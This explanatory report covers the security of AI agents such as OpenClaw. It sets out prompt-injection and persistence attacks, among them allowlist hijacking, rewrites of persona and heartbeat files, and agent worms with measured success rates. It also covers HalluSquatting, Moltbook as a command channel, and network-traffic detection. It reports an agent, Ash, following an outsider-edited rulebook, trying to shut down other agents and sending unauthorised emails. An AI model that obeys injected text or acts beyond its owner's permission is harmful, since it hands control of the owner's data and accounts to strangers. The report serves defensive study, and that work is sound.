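Even labels can carry instructions. Suwansathit and colleagues describe advisories in which the model received information about a Slack channel, headers in an error log, and the names of links and folders. These would be harmless data in ordinary software, but the researchers argue that for an agent "the context window is the program". The context window is all the text the model receives at one time.

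### Proposals for agent identity

Agents increasingly deal with other agents, shops and online services, which may need to know whom an agent works for. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to Shapira and colleagues, its priorities are agent identity, authorization and security. Identity and authorization are worth listing separately because the false Chris was a problem of identity, while the later Slack flaw let people whose identity was not in doubt do things they had no permission to do. A programmer still can't tell from these priorities what a gateway should check.

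Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, make a more detailed proposal, called the ABCD framework. It combines four kinds of evidence:

- an algorithmic fingerprint, which identifies the model
- a behavioural fingerprint, which records how the agent normally performs
- a cryptographic identity, which lets the agent prove who it is with a private key
- a delegation, which links its actions to a responsible person for a limited time

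The researchers argue that earlier schemes rely too much on outsiders. In one, a trusted company certifies which model an agent uses, so an attacker who compromises that company could get a different model certified. In another, called LOKA, participants vote on an agent's reputation, which may punish an impostor only after it has done harm. The ABCD framework is meant to detect a changed model from its behaviour and reject a false identity immediately.

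The fingerprints look hard to apply to an agent such as OpenClaw. Many owners rent a model from a company without receiving a copy, so they cannot calculate its fingerprint. Even if an owner has a copy, its fingerprint only identifies the file and does not prove that the agent is running it. Special hardware can help to prove that, but Ramil and colleagues leave it out so that the framework can work on more machines, and rely on the behavioural fingerprint to catch a substitution. An OpenClaw agent's behaviour also changes when its owner edits the instruction files or the agent adds to its memory, so the behavioural check would have to distinguish these changes from an attack.

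A cryptographic identity is more practical. If Chris had signed his requests and Ash's gateway had required a signature, a copied display name would have been useless. But the owner would have to keep the private key off the agent's machine, where an intruder could copy it. Ramil and colleagues reject identifiers issued by a central authority because agents can multiply quickly and work across platforms that do not trust one another. That objection is weaker when one person directs one agent through Telegram, which already gives both of them permanent account numbers.

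Delegation may be the most useful part, because it can limit what happens after a model has been misled. An owner could sign a permission that lets an agent spend up to $50 on train tickets before Friday. A shop that checked the permission could refuse a request for $500 or for a gift card, even if the agent's identity was genuine. IANS recommends that companies using agents now take a similar precaution by issuing login details only when needed and cancelling them at the end of each session. But if a hidden instruction led the agent to buy a $40 ticket for a stranger, the purchase would be within the owner's permission, and the shop would have no reason to refuse it.

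## How can an outsider take control of an agent through what it reads?

Sender checks do not cover the pages and files that an owner asks an agent to read. For example, a neighbour could add an instruction to the minutes of a residents' meeting for any AI assistant to forward the file to another address. Whether the agent forwards it depends on how the model interprets the instruction.

A language model receives its standing instructions, the owner's request and any file it reads as one long sequence of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the owner's words more weight than text that a tool returns. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a file, but no rule in the software prevents it from doing so. An IRC bot, by contrast, could upload a file full of commands without running any of them, because it looked for orders only in its channel.

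OpenClaw's design made the confusion worse in early 2026. McCauley and colleagues found that it used its own plain-text labels to mark things such as the model's reasoning, and that it did not remove imitations of them from outside text. A web page with a forged label could pass off part of its text as the model's own thinking. OpenClaw marked outside text as untrusted only if it came from webhooks, Gmail or certain tools, and its filter missed forged markers that differed slightly from the real ones. *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, by the security company research team Zenity Labs, likewise found nothing that detected or blocked injected orders apart from the model's own training.

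### From one action to lasting control

If the neighbour's line works, the agent forwards one file. McCauley and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison, who calls the conditions for such a leak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that lacks any one of these cannot leak private data in this way. Even after a successful leak, the neighbour does not control the agent, and would have to get it to read something else to give it a second order.

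To gain lasting control, an outsider has to use the first order to change something that outlives the conversation. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the usual pattern as a sequence:

W(*f*, *t*₁) ≺ R(*f*, *t*₂) ≺ A(*t*₃)

First, the agent writes the attacker's text to a file. The software later loads that file into the model's context, and the agent then does something risky, such as running a program or messaging another agent. The text does no harm on the disk until the model reads it again, so Zha and Wang argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing for an agent. Conventional computer security usually treats writing as the main threat to a system's integrity.

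### A document that adds a stranger to the allowlist

Zenity's demonstration begins with an employee who installs OpenClaw on a work computer, with GPT-5.2 as the model, and connects it to the company's Slack and Google Workspace. The attacker prepares a document that starts with ordinary business text and contains an order further down. When the agent processes the document for the employee, it also changes its own settings, adding a Telegram connection with a bot token the attacker created in advance and putting the attacker's account on the allowlist. The attacker then gets a message confirming the connection works.

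From then on the attacker can write to the agent as its owner would. Sender checks no longer help, because the attacker's account number is genuine and on the list. The company's Slack administrators cannot see the orders, since they are now sent through Telegram. Zenity Labs used the connection to find files on the computer, send their contents to an outside server and delete the originals.

The researchers then prepared for the loss of the Telegram connection. They had the agent create a scheduled task in Windows that ran every two minutes and added text to SOUL.md, the persona file, telling the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. If the owner removed the Telegram connection and repaired SOUL.md, the task would alter the file again within two minutes. Finally, the agent downloaded and ran an ordinary remote-control program, which made the computer a conventional bot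 that the attacker could control without the agent or its model.

The attack required no software flaw because it used only functions that OpenClaw offered. The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible but gives no success rate. Zenity recommends strong isolation and enforceable boundaries, but only in general terms and without testing any. One sensible boundary would be to require the owner to confirm, outside the chat, any new connection or sender. This boundary would also have to cover the shell, because otherwise the agent could type the confirmation itself.

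### A web page that changes the heartbeat file

In HiddenLayer's demonstration, the owner asks an OpenClaw agent to summarize a web page. An instruction hidden in the page leads the agent to download and run a script without asking the owner first. At that point the researchers could have done anything the agent had permission to do. They used the script to add a few lines to HEARTBEAT.md, the agent's task file, to show how an attacker could keep control.

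The new lines instructed the agent to visit the researchers' server, look for tasks and carry them out. The agent did this at each half-hourly heartbeat and whenever its owner greeted it, a trigger the researchers added to avoid waiting. One task made the agent send them all the keys and bot tokens in its settings. Web-based botnets also pulled their orders from a server, but here the owner had installed the program that fetched them on purpose.

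Leaving the task file empty gives an owner little protection, because the attack adds text to the file, which starts the heartbeats. OpenClaw's later, narrower heartbeat message does not help either, because the attacker's text is in the file.

Besides approval for tools and for changes to instruction files, McCauley and colleagues recommend replacing the general-purpose shell with separate, single-purpose tools. They also suggest placing a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected orders, at a single point that all text for the model must pass through. OpenClaw had no such point because its code sent text to the model by several routes. They are wary of using another language model as the judge, since the injected text may mislead it too. They did not test these measures.

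### A rulebook that an outsider can edit

Case 10 of *Agents of Chaos* involved an editable constitution for a Discord server. The text was on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing documents, and the memory file of the agent, Ash, held only the link, so the researcher needed neither a settings change nor a script.

One of the rules that led Ash to try to shut down other agents set aside a day for testing the agents' security. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash also sent unauthorised emails and explained the rules to other agents that asked about them.

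Requiring the owner to approve changes to memory files, as HiddenLayer recommends, would be a weak defence here. An owner who checked Ash's memory would see a link to some server rules, and the link would stay the same however often the rules changed. A better safeguard would be to store a hash of the approved document and ignore any version with a different hash. That would stop later edits from taking effect, but it would not protect an owner who approved a harmful first version.

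### Worms that spread between agents

Ash passed on the link without being told to, but a worm's instructions include an order to pass them on. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm for OpenClaw and measured how often it worked.

An infected agent in a shared channel persuades another agent to add text to AGENTS.md, the file that holds that agent's main rules. The text makes the agent carry out the attacker's task at the start of each session and try to infect other agents there whenever it writes in a shared channel. The researchers tested three ways of delivering the text: a link to a web page, a skill from ClawHub (the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills) and a message in the chat itself. They also tested three tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its computing power and fetching further orders from a web address.

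Each of the nine combinations was tested 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials in all. A trial counted as a success only if the agent changed its file, carried out the task after a restart and then included the worm's text in its answer to a routine message. This happened in 63% of trials. The rate was 84% for Minimax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% for Kimi-K2.5. An infected agent could try up to three times, and repeated attempts helped the attacker. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate, for example, rose from 54% after the first attempt to 78% after the last.

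The laboratory test was easier for the worm than a real chat would be. All the agents ran on one computer and exchanged messages through a simulated channel, with no people present to notice anything odd. The researchers infected the first agent themselves. An agent can also repeat the worm's text without the next agent obeying it, so the researchers separately tested 90 chains of up to five hops. The chains averaged 4.8 hops by skill and 4.1 by web page, but only 3.0 by chat message, because each model weakened the text by rewording it.

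Zhang and colleagues then tried defences on four of the models. The mildest written rules were general advice to be cautious, and the strictest forbade the agent to change its own instruction files because of a message, web page or skill.

| How the worm reached the next agent | Success, five models | Success, four models without added rules | Success, four models with the strictest rules |
|---|---|---|---|
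| Link to a web page | 51% | 54% | 25% |
| Skill from ClawHub | 82% | 81% | 50% |
| Message in the chat | 55% | 59% | 35% |
| Overall | 63% | 65% | 37% |

The strictest rules failed so often because, once an agent had accepted the worm's text, that text was in the same file as the rules. The model treated both as equally authoritative and tended to follow whichever had clearer steps.

Restricting shell commands stopped the attacker's tasks completely, so the overall success rate fell to zero. That rate was misleading, because the agent could still write files with a separate OpenClaw tool. It added the worm to AGENTS.md in 75% of trials and passed the text on in 70%. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers.

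Only the sandbox stopped the worm itself. The worm failed in all 180 trials because the agent changed a temporary copy of AGENTS.md that disappeared at the end of the session. The models date from around March 2026, and newer ones may resist injected orders better or worse. The sandbox should still stop the worm, because it does not depend on the model's judgement. However, an agent set up this way presumably can't save anything useful in its workspace files either, such as a preference for five-line summaries.

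Few owners seem to use the sandbox. The researchers examined 82 OpenClaw settings files that people had published on GitHub, and none had it turned on, although 51 required a login to the gateway. People who publish their settings may not be typical. Stricter controls may be unpopular because they take up owners' time. One owner complained on GitHub that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and the owner went back to an older version.

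Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, checks skills for suspicious commands before installing them. The check blocked the original worm every time. The researchers then rewrote the skill until it passed the check. The new version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw.

### How far could a worm spread?

Zhang and colleagues also projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents. In their model, each infected agent meets *k* others per round and infects each with probability *p*, while owners clean up a share *c* of the infected agents. The infected share eventually settles at

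1 − ln(1/(1 − *c*)) / ln(1 + *kp*)

With *k* = 5, *p* = 0.40 (the rate for Kimi, the most resistant model) and *c* = 0.05, the result is about 95%. If owners clean up half the infected agents each round, it falls to 37%.

The worm dies out when *kp* is no greater than *c*/(1 − *c*). At the average success rate (*p*) of 63% and with half the infected agents cleaned up per round (*c*), this happens if each agent meets fewer than about 1.6 others (*k*). The researchers assumed five rather than measuring it. An agent that only talks to its owner meets no others, so the 95% could apply only to agents that regularly share channels. Within such a group, though, occasional cleaning would not be enough to stop the worm.

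In a May 2026 study, Zha and Wang tested whether a worm could also cross from one agent program to another, using three open-source frameworks. They withheld the frameworks' names so that the developers could fix the problem first. The worm hid in files that agents check on a schedule, so it spread at the next heartbeat without human action. It completed three hops within each framework and three across different ones. They also used language models to find wordings that still worked after an agent summarised them. AgentWorm's chains in chat had been shorter because its wording lost its effect when summarised.

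Both models that Zha and Wang compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied in 100% of the tests. They are small models from 2024 and 2025, so this figure is a poor guide to how stronger models would behave. Agents also obeyed text from task files more readily than text from their identity or memory files, probably because the software presents a scheduled task as if the user had just asked for it. This finding may hold for longer than the 100% figure, though Zha and Wang describe the two rates only as "high" and "lower". In one test, an agent that could not run programs passed an order to one that could.

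OpenClaw now keeps heartbeat results out of messaging apps by default, so an infected task file no longer has an automatic route to a shared channel. The agent may still be able to use its message tool.

As a defence, Zha and Wang propose software that tracks where text came from and breaks the sequence of writing, reading and acting. It locks the main instruction files, refuses to load other files that may contain an outsider's text, and allows entries into memory only if they follow a fixed format. After the agent has read something from outside, the software blocks high-risk actions. They prove that no worm can complete the sequence under these rules, provided the software checks every read and labels everything the model writes under an outsider's influence. In tests on one of the three frameworks, the defence stopped all the attacks they had demonstrated.

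It would also have stopped Ash from acting on the edited constitution. But the list of high-risk actions includes sending email, so an agent that had just read a stranger's email could not answer it until something other than the model had cleared the text. Zha and Wang report that normal work continued in their tests. Many owners want an agent to read and answer email, though, and whether they could tolerate the defence would depend on the clearing step.

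### Waiting for a model to guess a wrong name

A worm needs a channel that agents share, but an attacker can also publish something harmful and wait for agents to fetch it by mistake. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this HalluSquatting, after hallucinations, the invented facts that language models produce.

Many programmers ask an agent to download a project from GitHub by its name alone. The full address also includes the owner's account name, which the model has to supply. Researchers asked six models for the download commands of 15 projects, 100 times each. For ten projects from 2025, the models gave the wrong address in 92.4% of answers. For five projects from 2018 or earlier, the rate was 0.9%, probably because the models had seen those addresses in training.

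In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the model named an owner account that did not exist, so anyone could have registered it. These names were predictable because the models often reused the project's name as the owner's, and models from different companies made the same guess. An attacker who registered one account could therefore receive requests from users of many models.

Skills have the same problem. The researchers asked OpenClaw to install the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, ten times with each of four models. It never installed the right one. In 38 of the 40 attempts, it tried the same shortened name, which nobody had registered.

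To test the whole attack, the researchers registered a wrongly guessed account name for a project that makes Apple's AirPods work with other devices. Agents that downloaded the false copy found instructions to run a script that collected passwords and keys, all of them fake. In other trials, the instructions had the agent misuse its own tools, for example by sending out a summary of the conversation. The researchers also tested OpenClaw and two related programs, using skills instead of a copied project. The success rate for the whole attack ranged from 20% to 100%.

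| Agent and model | What the attack did | Fetched the false copy | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex | Misused the agent's tools | 7 of 20 | 20% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | Ran a program | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | Ran a program | 10 of 10 | 40% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | Ran a program | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ran a program | 10 of 10 | 100% |

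These samples are small, so even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 70%. The percentages also apply only after a user has asked for the targeted project or skill. Some coding assistants acted on the harmful instructions only after the user asked a further question, such as how to run the project. The skill tests used newly installed agents with default settings and no memory of their users.

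Spira and colleagues warn that an agent could install an ordinary bot, through which the attacker would control the computer. They did not build a botnet, despite the paper's title. HalluSquatting would be a new way to infect machines, but the attacker could still send commands over an old channel such as IRC.

Searching the web before downloading prevents most of the GitHub mistakes. In 1,381 runs with the coding agent Cursor CLI, the address was right 93.4% of the time when the agent searched first and wrong 99.1% of the time when it didn't. How often agents searched depended on the model. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and never chose a wrong address, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% and was wrong in 71.5% on average. A developer could require the search, and a user can give the agent the full address. Newer models will probably know the projects from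 2025 but make the same mistakes with projects that appeared after their training.

Searching ClawHub is less reliable. Three of the skills in the study had Chinese documentation, and none appeared among the first ten results for an English request. An attacker's skill with an English description could rank above the real one.

### Could a Moltbook post command a botnet?

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, works much like Reddit, except that people are only supposed to watch. In early February 2026, it had about 14,000 topic forums and more than half a million posts and comments. It is attractive to an attacker because many agents read the same text, just as IRC bots received the same topic when they joined a channel.

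McCauley and colleagues called Moltbook "a nearly perfect distributed botnet service". They wrote that an attacker who posted an effective injected order in a popular forum would immediately have access to potentially millions of bots. They did not test this. The number is doubtful because some of the registered accounts may have belonged to people, and others to agents that no longer read the site. Control would also not be immediate, because agents read posts at different times. In AgentWorm's trials, a message from another agent worked 96% of the time on one model and 31% on another, and the attacking agent could make repeated attempts and give each target individual attention, which a public post could not do.

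The attacker would also need the agents to save the order or check back for new ones. Otherwise, each agent would act only once, and Moltbook could end the attack by deleting the post. More plausibly, a post could take lasting control of only the minority of its readers that have a compliant model, an unrestricted shell and no sandbox.

At the time, a badly configured Moltbook database let anyone read the agents' secret keys and post under their names, so an attacker could have used the account of an agent that others already trusted. Zenity Labs reports that agents have attacked one another on Moltbook. This confirms that the site is a source of hostile text, but attacks between agents do not by themselves amount to a botnet.

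### What attackers have done outside laboratories

In early 2026, criminals used ClawHub to distribute several skills that instructed OpenClaw to download Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and personal data from Apple computers. McCauley and colleagues do not report how many agents complied. As in the HalluSquatting scenario, the criminals used agents to get ordinary malware onto a machine. Skills were also the most successful route of attack in the AgentWorm trials. At the time, ClawHub had no way to distinguish an official skill from a malicious one. Zhang and colleagues recommend that it require an automatic check of each skill's code, a signature from the publisher and limits on what the skill may do. The experience with Hermes Agent suggests that the check alone would not be enough.

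A botnet reported in October 2026 got the addresses of its command servers from a poem on GitHub, and most of its victims were servers for AI software, so it looks at first like a much larger case. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) draws on the original investigation by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecom company Lumen. The team named the malware PoeLLM.

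The attackers scanned the internet for servers running outdated versions of programs such as LiteLLM, which connects software to language models, and Gotenberg, which converts documents to PDF. They sent these servers a request that exploited a known flaw and made the server download the malware, PoeLLM. PoeLLM then fetched the poem from GitHub and decoded it without any AI model acting on the text. It picked out four words at fixed places and looked them up in a built-in dictionary, where each word stood for a number. In one version, "driver" meant 92 and "diode" meant 119. The four numbers formed the address of the server that sent the malware its commands.

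The poem was therefore a dead drop, like Turla's comment on Britney Spears's Instagram photo. The operator changed the four words whenever the server moved, at least a dozen times according to *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026). The text contained no link or encrypted passage that might alert a reader or a scanner, and only someone with a copy of the malware could work out the address.

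The figure of 3,400 covers all servers infected since April. *A Botnet Used Poetry To Mine Crypto From Over 3,000 Servers* (Kenney, 2026) gives a peak of nearly 2,200 in June, with up to 800 active on a given day. The bots mined cryptocurrency and searched for more victims. Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs told Kapko that the malware could also let the operator misuse the AI models on these servers, but the team was still investigating whether anyone had done so.

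Another botnet, NadMesh, also searches for AI servers. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes how it collects their addresses from the search engine Shodan and prioritizes them for attack. It too breaks in through weaknesses in server software, and it can exploit more than 20 of them. According to the analysis, it was still at an early stage in July 2026. To protect against both botnets, the owner of an AI server needs to install updates and keep the server off the open internet. Better rules about which text a model may obey would not have stopped these attacks, because the attackers did not need a model to follow their instructions.

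## Can network traffic reveal a command channel?

A bot has to contact its operator, and whoever runs the network can record that contact even if the computer's owner notices nothing. In 2007 and 2008, researchers published three systems that searched such records for botnets. Rishi looked for suspicious IRC nicknames, while BotSniffer and BotMiner looked for groups of machines that behaved alike. An AI agent also exchanges messages with remote servers all day, so similar methods may flag a harmless agent or miss one that an outsider controls.

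### Ports, words and nicknames

The simplest filter checks port numbers. A port number identifies which program on a computer should handle a connection, and IRC servers usually use 6667. In an office where nobody chats on IRC, any connection to that port is worth investigating. Virus Bulletin's *Defeating IRC bots on the internal network* (2007) also suggested running a decoy IRC server inside the company to give early warning of bots.

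Operators can evade a port filter by choosing another port. Goebel and Holz found in *Rishi* that the stealthier botnets most often used port 80, which carries ordinary web traffic and which few firewalls block. A filter that looks for IRC commands works on any port, but a bot's author can rename them. In December 2006 the researchers came across bots that announced their nicknames with "SENDN" instead of "NICK" and replaced two other commands. Their detection tool, also called Rishi, detected these bots only because the author had left "JOIN" unchanged.

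Goebel and Holz ran Rishi at RWTH Aachen University, which had about 30,000 computer users. The program scored each IRC nickname and raised an alarm at ten points. A country code, the name of a Windows version, a special character or a pair of digits earned only one point each, because many people have these in their nicknames. A nickname earned ten points if it matched one of 52 known bot patterns or closely resembled a nickname that had already set off an alarm.

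Suppose Rishi has flagged "RBOT|DEU|XP-1234" and then encounters "RBOT|CHN|XP-5678", which matches none of its patterns. The new name gets three points for "RBOT", "CHN" and "XP", two for the vertical bars and two for the digits. These seven points are too few for an alarm, but the name also shares more than half of its two-character fragments with the flagged one, which adds ten points for a total of 17.

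In 14 days, Rishi found 82 infected machines and wrongly flagged five. Nobody knew how many bots were on the network, but a second system, Blast-o-Mat, gives a rough idea of how many Rishi missed. Blast-o-Mat, which looked for scanning, spam and attempts to infect decoys, detected 54 machines. Rishi had found 34 of them, or 63%. Some of the other 20 may not have used IRC. Rishi's main advantage was speed, since it could detect a bot at login, sometimes hours before the bot sent any spam.

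Nickname patterns go out of date, and the Rishi project was still announcing new ones on its page in August 2012. Some bots avoided patterns. One trojan chose from a list of 32,398 nicknames that looked like ordinary names followed by two digits, and blocking them all would probably have affected many real users. Rishi also flagged other researchers who were tracking botnets, because their decoys used the same kind of nickname as the bots.

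### Machines that react together

A bot's nickname is easy to change, but an operator who orders a thousand machines to scan for victims cannot avoid generating the scanning traffic. BotSniffer therefore groups the computers that connect to the same server and checks how many of them react within periods of a few minutes. A reaction can be an IRC message or an activity such as scanning, sending spam or downloading a program. If more than about half the group reacts in the same period, BotSniffer counts that as a crowd.

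BotSniffer can also compare the text of IRC messages. To score the similarity of two messages, it splits each into overlapping two-character fragments, then divides twice the number of shared fragments by the total number in both. The messages "done 12" and "done 15" have six fragments each and share five, so their similarity is 10/12, or 0.83. Bots reporting on the same task produce many pairs this similar, while people in a conversation rarely do.

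*BotMiner*, by largely the same team (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues), does not need the bots to share a server or use a known protocol, and it could also find peer-to-peer botnets. It groups computers whose connections are similar in rhythm and size, measured by connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. Separately, it groups computers that do the same suspicious thing, such as scanning the same port. A computer in groups of both kinds becomes a suspect.

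| System | Traffic examined | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi | 14 days on a live university network | 82 machines, out of an unknown number | 5 machines |
| BotSniffer | 189 days of IRC traffic and nearly 8 hours of all traffic from a US campus, plus 8 botnets | All 8 botnets | 11 of 6,848 IRC servers |
| BotMiner | 10 days of traffic from a US campus, plus 8 botnets | Every bot in six botnets, 258 of 259 in another and 3 of 4 in the last | 0 to 1% of computers per day |

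BotSniffer and BotMiner achieved their high detection rates partly on artificial botnets. In each test, five of the eight botnets ran in the researchers' laboratory, with four or five bots each. BotMiner's other three botnets were much larger, but the recordings lacked most of the attack traffic. The researchers assumed that BotMiner would have detected the scanning or spam, and for two of the three they ran the malware separately to confirm that it produced such traffic. BotMiner's test is therefore better evidence of its ability to group similar connections than of its chances of catching a botnet in practice.

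### How much evidence is enough?

A single crowd is weak evidence, because fifty employees may download the same update on the same morning. BotSniffer therefore adds up the evidence from several rounds, using a method called a sequential test. After each round, it adds this number to a running total:

ln[P(observation | botnet) / P(observation | normal)]

The fraction compares the probability of the observation in a botnet with its probability in a normal group. Taking the natural logarithm, ln, allows the results of different rounds to be added instead of multiplied. A round with a crowd raises the total, and a round without one lowers it.

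The administrator chooses acceptable rates of false alarms (α) and missed botnets (β). BotSniffer reports a botnet when the total reaches ln[(1 − β)/α] and clears the group when the total falls to ln[β/(1 − α)]. It keeps monitoring the group while the total is between these two values.

Suppose a crowd forms in 80% of rounds in a botnet and in 20% of rounds in a normal group, and the administrator sets both error rates at 1%. The upper threshold is ln 99, or about 4.60, and the lower one is −4.60. Each crowd adds ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and each round without one subtracts the same amount. Three crowds in a row give 4.16, which is just too little, and a fourth brings the total to 5.55. If one round goes the other way, the decision takes longer:

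| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running total | 1.39 | 2.77 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 4.16 | 5.55 |

With these probabilities, BotSniffer would need between six and seven rounds on average to reach a decision about a botnet. It can need fewer for larger groups, because many machines are less likely than two to send similar messages by chance.

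The error rates hold only if the rounds are independent, and people's behaviour often isn't independent. In one IRC channel, several people sent rows of @ signs at about the same time, and BotSniffer wrongly classified them as bots. When one person starts a joke like this, others join in, so one round of similar messages makes another more likely. Gu and colleagues set α at 0.5%, and the actual rate of false alarms was still only 0.16%. All 11 false alarms came from a version of the test that monitors one computer and compares the messages it receives from others in the channel, while the group tests produced none.

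An operator who knows about the test can tell the bots to wait for random periods, even days, before they react, so that fewer groups of bots react within the same time window. But the operator then loses quick control of the botnet, and some of the machines will be switched off when they are due to react.

### Why most alarms can be false

Because nearly all the computers on most networks are healthy, even a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.5% can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. On a network of 100,000 machines, 50 of them infected, a detector that catches 95% of the infected machines would raise about 48 correct alarms. It would also raise about 500 false alarms, from 0.5% of the 99,950 healthy machines. Only about one alarm in eleven would be correct, and the administrator couldn't tell which.

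A better detection rate would hardly help, because catching all 50 infected machines would add only two or three correct alarms. But cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about ten false alarms, and more than four in five alarms would be correct.

Combining two tests can also reduce false alarms. If a second test had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would flag about 45 infected machines and only two or three healthy ones. BotMiner takes a similar approach by using two kinds of group. In practice, the mistakes overlap. Many of BotMiner's false alarms came from computers that had downloaded programs from the same kind of harmless website, and a download can affect both tests.

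The base rate also helps explain why Rishi had so few false alarms for each correct one. It checked only IRC users, and bots were common among them. On one day in February 2007, Rishi detected four bots and added 113 nicknames to its list of harmless ones, so bots may have made up as much as 3% of the nicknames it checked, compared with 0.05% of the machines in the example above. When malware moves from IRC to a service that half the office uses, defenders lose this advantage even if their detector works as well as before.

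### What encryption and shared platforms hide

Word filters like Rishi's fail when the traffic is encrypted, as it is on Telegram, Discord and AI services. BotSniffer can no longer compare message text, but it can still detect several machines starting to scan at the same time. An observer also sees the server's address and the time and size of each packet.

The observer can often see the website's name too, because programs send it unencrypted at the start of a connection. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name. Canale and Soulis (2026) write in *Detecting Shadow AI* that this may not conceal the destination if the observer can see the server's address or the DNS lookup made before the connection.

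Encrypted messages can leak information through their sizes alone. *CoCoSpot* (Dietrich, Rossow and Pohlmann, 2013) used the sequence of message lengths, among other features, to recognise botnet command channels without reading the messages. AI assistants can leak information similarly when they send their answers a few letters at a time. Canale and Soulis cite an experiment in which researchers used the lengths of these pieces to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's answers and infer the topic of 53%.

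Shared platforms cause a different problem, because an observer can no longer learn much from a connection's destination. A connection to Discord might come from a person, an agent or malware such as ChaosBot. BotMiner ignored traffic to the hundred most popular websites in the United States and the world, so it would have missed ChaosBot's channel if Discord had been on that list. The researchers excluded those sites to save computing time and acknowledged that a botnet could exploit this. An administrator can remove the exceptions, but then has to separate a few malicious connections from many normal ones.

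If malware uses a popular site only to find the address of another server, as Turla did with Instagram, the connection to that server remains visible. If all communication goes through the platform, the most useful clue may be which program opened the connection. Discord traffic is normal from Discord's own app but suspicious from an unknown program in a temporary folder. The computer's operating system can tell the two apart, but a monitor at the edge of the network cannot, because packets do not identify the program that sent them.

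### Can an observer recognise an agent?

Several recent studies show that encrypted traffic can reveal which agent or model somebody is using. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that counts packets and bytes in short time intervals. An agent that searches the web and then writes a summary produces two bursts of traffic, while one that generates an image sends some text, pauses, then sends a large file. AgentPrint distinguished five such kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. It also identified 50 individual agents with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, of 0.866 out of a maximum of 1.

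The researchers wrote their prompts to make each agent use its special functions, and casual requests would probably be harder to recognise. They also studied company-hosted agents that people use through a browser, so the score may not apply to an OpenClaw gateway on a laptop. They present the result as a threat to privacy. In a test with 49 volunteers, knowing which agents a person preferred was enough to place their occupation among the three most likely of 12 categories in 69.1% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing.

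In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten language models and identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. They could also tell which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy, and could still detect the task from one agent's traffic. Their observer had examples from every model and task in advance and knew when each exchange began and ended. On an office network, traffic from many programs overlaps, and the observer may never have seen some of the agents.

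None of this shows whether an agent is doing something harmful. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that question. They recorded 3,114 runs in which agents carried out 20 tasks, including writing attack code and breaking into a practice website. The traffic reflected some of the agents' actions. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searched the web, nearly all the traffic went to the company supplying the model, which ran the search for it. When Claude Code opened a particular page, it looked up the site's address and downloaded the page directly.

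Li and colleagues tested 13 existing programs for classifying traffic, and all were more than 90% accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones. However, the test set contained 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones, so a program that labeled every run harmless would have been 90.4% accurate. One of the 13 had that same accuracy and caught three of the 20 malicious runs. Seven caught fewer than half. Another, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17 and raised two false alarms. But if only one run in a thousand were malicious, the same rates would produce about 1,060 false alarms and 85 correct ones per 100,000 runs.

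In the malicious runs, the agents were doing what their users had asked, so we cannot tell from the data whether an agent's traffic changes when an outsider takes control. An intruder who asks for a summary of the owner's files may produce much the same traffic as an owner who makes the same request.

Canale and Soulis's program, Agent Detector, works from inside Windows computers to look for agents that employees have installed without permission. They argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent, because for any agent somebody could write a "behavioural twin", a program that does the same things but contacts a service unrelated to AI. To test this, they wrote a simple imitation agent that contacted Anthropic's service every five seconds and ran harmless commands in a shell. Its twin ran the same script but contacted a public index of Python software.

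A rule that looked for an encrypted web connection and a shell flagged both programs, two other twins, and the ordinary installation of a software package. Agent Detector, which checks whether the connection goes to a known AI service, flagged none of the nine harmless programs in the test and found all 12 imitation agents in most of the repeated runs. But the researchers had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results from the same test, and they used only one computer, so it may perform worse elsewhere.

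Agent Detector can also miss agents because of when it scans. Many AI services share server addresses with unrelated websites, and the program can tell them apart only while Windows caches the name it looked up, which lasts one to five minutes. It detected an agent that worked intermittently in about one scan in three. It normally scans once an hour, so it could easily miss a short task. It also missed an agent inside a virtual Linux system and one that reached its model through an unfamiliar intermediary. A network monitor would have difficulty with the intermediary too, and it could not detect an agent whose model runs on the same computer.

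### Whose orders is the agent following?

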